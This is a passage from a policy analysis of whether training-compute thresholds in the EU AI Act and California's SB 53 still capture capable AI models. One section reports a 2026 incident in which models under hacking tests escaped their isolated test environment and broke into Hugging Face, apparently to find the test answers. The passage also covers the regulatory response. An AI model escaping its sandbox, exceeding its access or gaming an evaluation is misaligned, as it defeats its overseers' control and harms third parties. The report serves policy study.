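Scher and Shah differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that, a year later, the model using the least compute to score 65 would need about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold drop. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold drop, and added that the index overstates what he would count as catch-up.

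The choice of capability level also affected estimates in older work. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives a halving time of 7.7 months for the compute needed to classify images with 60 percent accuracy, but only about three weeks for 88 percent accuracy. The levels that matter to regulators are those that models have only just reached, and estimated halving times for these levels tend to be very short because there are few models to fit and the first one often uses more compute than necessary.

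*The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, reports that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level fell 5 to 10 times a year. The fall was about threefold a year after the researchers restricted the sample to open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that threefold figure with the 2024 estimate and a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. The first concerns the cost of using models, whereas compute thresholds concern only training. The second does concern pre-training, and the third is only a guess.

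The table compares estimates of training efficiency. The last column shows how long the central rate would take to use up a tenfold margin over the threshold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central gain per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 | None comparable | 3.1 years |
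| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, as revised | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, distilled ones left out | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, one author's judgment | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57; Scher's overall view is 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months, at 20 |

The catch-up evidence seems to support a reduction of about tenfold a year, but it would be a mistake to project that rate over many years. At twentyfold a year, matching the capability of a 10^26 run from October 2023 would take about 10^22 operations by December 2026, a thirtieth of what GPT-3 used, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about its own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain per year would imply a millionfold gain between two models whose designs are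 not that different. The high catch-up rates describe the first year or two after a capability appears, which is when a threshold like 10^26 stops covering that capability.

### Where the gains come from

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to explain the gains of 2012 to 2023 by measuring the effects of individual improvements. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even after adding published estimates for other innovations, they fell well short of the 22,000-fold total that the 2024 paper implies.

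Two changes made up most of the difference, because their benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a new rule, published in 2022, for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. When extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year.

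The largest experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the team extrapolated the results to above 10^22, still a thousandth of the EU threshold. They also left out post-training and had to rely on others' rough estimates of the contribution from data. Epoch AI suspects that better data, including text written by other models, explains much of the recent progress.

If the result holds, a single g is less reliable, because a developer with a small budget gains less from the same discoveries than one with a large budget. A requirement might then fall quickly from 10^27 to 10^26 operations and slowly from 10^23 to 10^22. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the rate could be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, and that they lacked the data to test this. The worked figure of 4 × 10^23 is therefore less certain than the estimate that a tenfold margin lasts 1.3 years.

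The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a refinement called mixture of experts. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year because the models get bigger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. The right baseline for a law passed in 2023 or later is a transformer of that date, since no developer would have built a leading model from LSTMs by then. So part of the historical threefold rate may be a gain that developers had already made before any threshold existed. Scher avoids this problem by comparing only models from 2023 onward, but his sample is smaller and depends on estimates of compute that developers rarely confirm.

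### Why the leading models can stay above the line

Algorithmic progress doesn't by itself bring the leading models below a threshold. A developer that uses 10^27 operations to train each new model remains at ten times the 10^26 threshold, even if better methods make each model more capable. Its models fall below the threshold only if it decides to use less compute.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of improving compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets. They imagine a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a capability X that nobody can yet reach. As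 efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the mid-sized one, and eventually the individual, by which time the large company has long had better capabilities.

Suppose the largest training run equals the threshold of 10^26 operations in year zero, and the largest runs then grow 4.5 times a year, in line with the growth that Pistillo and colleagues report. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that leading developers first reach in year one stays covered for 1.4 years, and one they first reach in year two stays covered for 2.7 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, those periods are about 8 and 16 months. Growth in training runs therefore keeps each new capability covered for longer than the one before. This effect weakens if growth slows, and Epoch AI observes that over the past year capabilities have improved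 without much growth in training compute.

Pilz and colleagues also identify conditions in which leaders lose their advantage. Smaller developers catch up completely on tasks that have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a bigger training run adds nothing. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, models on both sides of a compute threshold will be equally good at it. Leaders may also publish their models' weights, which gives others the capability at once without a training run, whereas keeping their methods secret slows the spread.

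Whether algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold cover too little therefore depends on what legislators wanted to cover. The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Once dozens of companies can reproduce a capability, models with only that capability are no longer among the most advanced, so leaving them out is consistent with the Act's aim. The 2023 executive order instead listed specific abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model with that ability is as dangerous when trained with 10^24 operations as with 10^26, so under a law with that aim, each year of catch-up progress leaves more dangerous models uncovered.

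### Whether defenses can keep pace

If people have had time to prepare for a capability, it may do less harm once developers can build it with less compute than the threshold. Pilz and colleagues argue that the critical time to prepare is between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to careless or malicious users. On this view, a compute threshold still works as an early warning, because the developers it covers encounter the capability first. Governments could learn from their reports what smaller developers will be able to build a year or two later.

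The same leaders may also help with defense. A company with the strongest model can search widely used software for flaws and have them fixed before anyone with a weaker model finds them. It also has more computers, so it can run many copies of its model at once, which helps even after a capability has reached its ceiling and the attacker's model is just as good.

The length of the period depends on g. A tenfold margin lasts 25 months at a threefold annual gain and 9 months at a twentyfold one. A software company can write a patch in weeks, although many customers install it late, but nine months is a short time to pass a law, fund an agency or develop a vaccine.

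Pilz and colleagues also think some fields, mainly biology, favor the attacker regardless of who has the better model. Even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Companies have little commercial reason to build defenses for the public, so governments may have to pay for them. Some defenses would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which creates new risks. A hostile state can train models much closer to the frontier than an individual can, which leaves defenders with a smaller lead.

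The analysis by Pilz and colleagues is theoretical and does not measure how long defenders take or how often they succeed. It gives a reason why lost coverage might do limited harm, but no evidence that it will. Where attackers have the advantage, they also propose controlling the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which remain necessary however cheap the model becomes.

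## Which sources of capability does training compute leave out?

Better algorithms yield more capability from each operation counted toward a threshold. Since 2023, developers have also changed how they make models, and some of the computation that now matters isn't counted. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Pre-training compute was then a fair guide to what a model could do, but it has become less reliable.

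If only pre-training algorithms had changed, legislators could correct for drift by lowering the threshold every few years. But when developers change how they build models, a law can have an up-to-date threshold and still use an outdated definition of what to count.

### What the rules count

The most detailed accounting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. Developers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

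The annex also lists compute that developers may leave out, such as compute used for safety testing or for research that improves the model only through what the researchers learn from it. The Commission says the list may change as technology evolves. The Commission could therefore change the reach of the AI Act through conversion, by redefining which compute counts without changing the 10^25 figure.

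American developers have much less guidance. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the subject in one sentence and does not define the "material modifications" that developers must count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two open sets of accounting guidelines. One was the Commission's draft, and the other came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies.

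The rules also differ for a company that modifies someone else's model. In the EU, it takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. SB 53 is unclear on whether the original developer's training compute counts toward the second company's total.

| Source of capability | Does the EU count it? | Do California, New York and Illinois count it? |
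|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | No | Not mentioned |
| Reasoning at the time of use | No | Not mentioned |
| Training spread over many sites | Yes, wherever the chips are | Yes, wherever the chips are |

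### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

For years, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning could also teach a model to work through hard problems step by step, and other developers adopted the method.

Epoch AI compares o1 at its highest setting with GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI probably built it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 95 and 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates that o1's additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not published the compute figures. The comparison also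 doesn't isolate the effect of the additional training, because o1 spends longer on each answer.

An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek is a cleaner example because it followed one model, R1-Zero, through reinforcement learning. The model scored 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start and 71 percent after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

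Current laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, although Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised regulators to count only pre-training. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so measuring again after every small modification would have been a burden for little gain.

That advice soon became outdated. Epoch AI reports that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in about four to seven months. Its growth has to slow once it uses a large share of a developer's chips, because it can then grow only as fast as the developer's total compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) agrees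 that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training, but doesn't give its share of compute.

The laws also count all operations equally, whether developers use them for pre-training or reinforcement learning. In the o1 example, the counted total rises by less than a tenth while the share of science questions the model gets wrong falls by more than half. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much pre-training compute is equivalent to one unit of reinforcement learning compute. The ratio probably depends on how good the pre-trained model was, and it may fall as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

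### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

Distillation is older than the current laws. DistilBERT, an early "student" model, kept 97 percent of the performance of its larger "teacher" with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Leading companies now use distillation more widely. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of the much larger Behemoth. The reason is commercial, since small models answer faster and cost less to run.

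A full account of a student model's compute would include its own training, the teacher's generation of outputs for it, and the teacher's own training. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training. For DistilBERT, including it would raise the total from 3 percent of the teacher's training compute to 103 percent, a factor of 34.

Counting only the student's training run ignores most of the computation behind what it knows, and counting the teacher's full run as well would put every student of a large model above the threshold, however weak the student was. Neither total is a good measure of ability. In the EU, the Commission can partly address this by designating models below the threshold, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Under the state laws, a company that trains a teacher above 10^26 operations is still a covered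 developer, but SB 53 requires a published report only for each new frontier model, so a student below the threshold needs none.

Synthetic data are text or exercises that a model generates for training. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on material written by GPT-4o, and producing that material took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data when the data are not public, even if the developer discards some of them, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

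*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for this requirement to be removed. It argued that the compute spent on generating data has no direct connection to the data that end up in the final training mixture. The final guidelines kept the requirement but exempt public data and failed experiments.

The dispute makes a limited difference to the total, since even phi-4's quarter is smaller than the 30 percent error that the Commission accepts. The bigger problem is that the compute spent on the data is a poor measure of their value, because the data pass on some of what a stronger model has learned. Developers now also use models to design whole practice environments for other models, with tasks, tools and grading rules, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Counting operations is a poor way to judge the quality of such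 an environment.

Reward models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so their quality limits what the model can learn. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" of this kind for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models. Epoch AI considers this compute substantial but gives no figure.

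### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A trained model can give better answers if it computes for longer, for example by writing out many intermediate steps or by producing several answers and choosing the best. Researchers knew this before 2023, but since o1, developers have also trained models to reason at length. Training compute leaves out this extra computation because it happens at inference, when the model is answering.

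In the most cited estimate of the effect, Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The study predates o1 and covers several kinds of improvement, so it is a rough guide to how much reasoning alone contributes.

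Tools also add capability that training compute does not measure. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model far better at programming by giving it access to other software. Such products keep improving after release, so a model can become more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, while its training compute and legal status stay the same.

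*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. A practical reason is that a developer knows a model's training compute at release but cannot know how long each user will let it work on a problem. A law could instead be based on what a model can do with a stated amount of computation per answer, but that would be a test of capability rather than a compute threshold.

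### Training spread over many sites

Electricity supply gives developers a reason to divide a large training run among several data centers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter essay, gives the example of five two-gigawatt sites instead of one ten-gigawatt site. Universities and small companies would also like to pool their chips. This is technically difficult because all the chips are adjusting the same model and must keep exchanging updates, and long distances slow that exchange. In 2024 nobody knew how many sites could work together or how far apart they could be.

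Distributed training does not weaken the link between compute and capability. A run of 10^26 operations uses the same amount of compute whether it is split across five buildings or done in one, and both the EU and the state laws count the total. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats distributed training as still needing a large amount of compute overall.

Splitting a training run across several companies' computers makes the total compute harder to check, because no company sees the whole run. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage of compute thresholds that companies renting out computers can confirm a developer's figures without seeing its methods. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* examines how regulators might verify both declared and undeclared runs, and concludes that they need standard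 methods.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Researchers were debating several of these gaps before the AI Act entered into force. In July 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure. She also argued that training compute leaves out capability gained from distillation, longer reasoning and tools, and treats a model with safety training as no less risky than the same model without it. She warned that a threshold set too high would become "decorative".

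Part of her evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker than they look because they concern size rather than training compute, which also depends on the amount of text. A small model trained on far more text may have used as much compute as a large one.

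Her example from biology is more direct. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, and at least one model had already used six times that many without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. She thought this threshold might be too low.

Heim and Koessler replied later that year. They accepted that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it is linked to risk only through prediction error and capability, and each link is loose. But they argued that better measures, such as tests of dangerous abilities, come too late to identify models before training starts. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they wanted the threshold to serve only as a first filter, with most safety measures depending on the closer examination that follows. Similarly, EU law already requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess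 their systemic risks.

They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and advised regulators to update the threshold. Their case assumed that the biggest training runs would keep producing the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the same ground, noting that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

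In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, some of them much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure appears to include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that, because McCandlish said "most", the strongest Claude models may have used more.

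This is one company's statement about itself, and Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The statement also doesn't show how much of the gain came from distillation or synthetic data. But if it is accurate, it supports Hooker on the main dispute, whether a fixed compute threshold keeps identifying the models that deserve attention. Calling the threshold a first filter does not answer this evidence, because later tests will clear harmless models that the filter flags, but a model it misses never reaches those tests.

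The evidence supports Heim and Koessler on a narrower point, that compute is still useful for finding capable models if regulators adjust the threshold. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis of AI development, and he expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more of the Claude models.

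## Do the thresholds now cover too few models, or too many?

McCandlish's statement suggests that the 10^26 threshold misses strong models. Forecasts from 2025 suggested that it would cover too many, with more than 200 models above it by 2030. Both can be right, because a fixed threshold can miss a strong model that was trained efficiently and cover a weaker one whose developer had more chips available. For the 10^26 threshold, the evidence of missed models is now stronger. The EU's 10^25 threshold misses fewer strong models, but it also covers many that are no longer among the most advanced.

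### Leading models below 10^26

McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses for training, according to IT之家. Large developers usually keep these figures secret. He accepted that publishing Anthropic's would help its competitors, but he thought the effect on regulation mattered more.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, repeated the claim the same day, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This adds little confirmation, because both men work for Anthropic. McCandlish gave no total for any model and no accounting method, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim. The accounting method could determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. If a developer counted 8.5 × 10^25 operations without generating synthetic data, and that step added a quarter, as it did for phi-4, the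 total would be about 1.06 × 10^26. McCandlish says some models are far below the threshold, and for those the method would make no difference.

An older statement from Anthropic fits his account. In March 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick, whose note Willison (2025) reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. For a rough check, suppose Anthropic spent $40 million on chips at $4 an hour. That buys 10 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10^10 seconds. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at 30 percent of that speed would perform about 10^25 operations in that time. With $80 million, a price of $2 an hour and 50 percent of the rated speed, the total would be about 7 × 10^25. Both estimates are below 10^26, but the second is about seven times the first, even though both start from the same disclosure.

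Anthropic also told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. If Epoch AI's estimate of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used at most about three times as much compute, which is less than one year's growth in the industry's largest runs.

McCandlish did not name the models above the threshold. Kaplan listed four recent Claude models from smallest to largest pre-training scale: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If only one of them is above 10^26, it is probably Fable 5.2. A law that covered only the strongest Claude model would still cover the one that matters most for early warning. But McCandlish also said that some models below the threshold had advanced the frontier when they came out.

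SB 53 ties some duties to the developer and others to individual models. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It must protect employees who report dangers, whichever model they work on, but it must publish a safety report only for new or substantially modified models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore be covered even if most of its models were not. The law would not apply to an equally capable company that had never begun a training run of that size, so that company's employees would not have its protection.

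So far, the public has probably lost little information about Claude. Anthropic publishes system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, even for small models such as Haiku 5.5. But it could stop doing so for any model below the threshold.

SB 53 includes a finding, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. This shows that California's legislators deliberately left such models out in 2025. McCandlish describes a gap the finding does not mention, in which the law misses frontier models from one of the largest developers. The law was written for these models, so missing them departs more clearly from its aim than missing a start-up's model that is behind the frontier.

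Smaller developers are also catching up quickly in at least one dangerous field. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed models in cyber abilities by six to seven months in October 2026. The best was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If such developers use as little compute as DeepSeek did for V3.2-Exp, an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a cyber ability can appear in uncovered models well under a year after it appears in covered ones. A model trained with that little compute would also fall below the EU threshold, although the Commission could still designate it.

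### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the system connecting their isolated test environment to the internet. They escaped through it and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to look for the test answers. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released.

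Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which is based on harm rather than compute. McCandlish, however, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. If he is right, the incident is the most serious known case of under-coverage, but the public evidence doesn't confirm his claim.

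A reportable incident must involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and must be of a listed kind. The list in National Law Review includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's safety controls. The law treats a risk as catastrophic at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known death or injury and no damage on that scale. Deception is the closest category, but the statute limits it to conduct that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

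So the reporting duty would not have covered the incident even if both models were far above the compute threshold. If they were below it, the incident met neither condition. OpenAI has not published training compute for either model, so neither is known to be below 10^26. McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his remark can't be based on inside knowledge of OpenAI's compute totals.

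His point may apply better to his own company. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. If most of Anthropic's models are below the threshold, some of the models involved may be too, and a broader definition of an incident would not help unless the threshold also changed.

In August, OpenAI proposed that California amend the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the gap in the list of incidents, but the amendment would still apply only to "frontier models", which the law defines by their compute. Lowering the compute threshold without changing the list would still have left the July incident unreported.

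### What California proposed

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of cases in which developers lose control of a model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that he was responding to these hacks and to growing public alarm. California's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting four outside experts.

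The agency responded to the July incident by proposing a much lower threshold of harm. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. Companies would also have to report how they divide their computing power, including the share used to run AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. These measures would regulate compute by how it is used rather than by how much went into a single model.

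None of the recommendations in the governor's summary or the longer list by the news organization CalMatters would change the 10^26 figure. Accounts differ on who would have to follow the new standards. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company.

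Whether the compute threshold still matters could depend on which companies the new duties cover. If legislators attach the duties to SB 53's existing definitions, a loss-of-control report might be mandatory only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Standards for all AI companies would need a new definition, perhaps without a compute figure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of covered companies among the decisions California still has to make. Ziosi and colleagues see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. On that view, leaving capable models below the threshold means later policymakers will have less evidence about them.

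In June 2025, before the state passed the law, an expert report that Newsom commissioned concluded that fixed compute thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s new roadmap for frontier AI policy*. A small model that helps someone design malware could escape scrutiny, while a large one that companies use only to analyze business data could face unnecessary rules. The experts wanted regulators to consider how a model behaves in tests and where people use it, as well as its size.

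### Counting the models above each threshold

In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The EU threshold of 10^25 already covered many more. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above it by June 2025, and in 2024 developers had announced more than two a month on average.

Epoch AI also made a projection in 2025 that is often cited in policy debates, of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a separate forecast that year in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training, then divided it among larger and smaller models in proportions based on past data. Their 90 percent interval for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models above 10^25, and 45 to 148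 above 10^26.

The two forecasts agree fairly well, since steady growth from 30 models to 200 would give roughly 100 at about the end of 2028. But both rely on past trends in training compute, and Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data, so the agreement provides limited support for either forecast. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. For a rule that instead covered any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

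The growth in computing power makes these projections plausible. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As computation gets cheaper, smaller developers can also afford to reach the threshold. At $2 an hour for a chip that runs at 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The same run would cost less than $40 million in four years if prices keep falling at their past rate.

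Anthropic's statement is a reason to doubt the higher counts. Forecasters assumed that developers would use bigger budgets for bigger training runs. If a leading company kept most of its models below 10^26 during a year of rapid progress, others may do the same and use the extra chips for experiments or for serving customers. Outside estimates of past runs may also be too high, as McCandlish says they are for Claude. The number of models now above 10^26 is therefore uncertain, and the forecast of 200 is weak evidence about 2030.

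A higher count of covered models does not by itself show that a threshold covers too many. Legislators who wanted information about every model with a dangerous ability would welcome 200 reports if all 200 models had it. The American state laws also limit the burden by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heavier duties. And 200 covered models could belong to far fewer than 200 companies, because a large developer may release several models a year.

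The EU's case is different because the AI Act reserves its stricter duties for the most advanced models, so the number of models covered can be compared with that aim. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. By late 2026 that model was far behind the most advanced models but still above the threshold. A new model with the same compute and similar ability would also be presumed to pose a systemic risk, unless its developer persuaded the Commission otherwise. Each exception takes work for both the developer and the Commission, and there will be more of them as training runs of that size become common.

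Developers can also respond to a threshold by staying just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some critics of SB 53 worry companies will do this. Anthropic's totals are not good evidence of it, because the company disclosed them voluntarily and asked for a lower threshold. But if a company did limit its training runs to avoid the law, outsiders would also see strong models trained with slightly under 10^26 operations.

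### How both errors grow at once

The number of covered models can rise while the models left out also get stronger, because the threshold measures how much compute developers use and not how efficiently they use it. Suppose two companies each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations this year, half the American threshold. Over the next year, one increases its compute 2.5-fold and keeps its old methods. Its next model takes 1.25 × 10^26 operations and is covered. The other uses the same compute as before but triples its algorithmic efficiency, which is equivalent to using 1.5 × 10^26 operations with this year's methods. Its model should be slightly stronger than the first company's, but the law doesn't cover it.

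Something similar happened in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out within days of each other. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI scores both models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The table sets those scores beside what outsiders know about the models' compute. The only company statement about total compute is Anthropic's, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 operations. The other figures are estimates or inferences from them.

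| Model | Training compute | How uncertain | Score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About 4 × 10^25 | Outside estimate; could be as high as 10^26 | 127 | Probably not |
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-4o's total plus less than a tenth | Assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o | 142.5 | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 3 × 10^25 | Outside estimate; Anthropic says only that it is below 10^26 | 140 | No |
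| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 2 × 10^26 | Inferred from OpenAI's past scaling | 137 | Probably |
| o3 (April 2025) | Up to twice GPT-4o's total | Inferred from o1 | 149 | Probably not |

The range for GPT-4o comes from two estimates. Epoch AI's is about 4 × 10^25 operations. The other assumes that OpenAI used 32,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for three months at 40 percent of that speed, which gives about 10^26. That higher figure would put o1 and o3 at or above the threshold too.

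The GPT-4.5 estimate relies on a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that each half-step in the company's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pre-training compute. Ten times GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 gives 2 × 10^26. The o3 estimate builds on the one for o1. OpenAI indicated that o3 used about ten times as much additional training compute as o1, and o3's additional compute would at most have matched GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

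The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 is the safest because it depends least on these inferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the threshold does not cover, scored three points higher with perhaps a sixth of the compute. That is a small lead on a scale that Anthropic calculated itself, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unlike GPT-4.5, could reason at length before answering. But a threshold that worked as legislators hoped would not have covered the weaker model while missing the stronger one. xAI's Grok 3 is a similar case, since it only matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on benchmarks and outsiders estimate that it took 3 to 5 × 10^26 operations.

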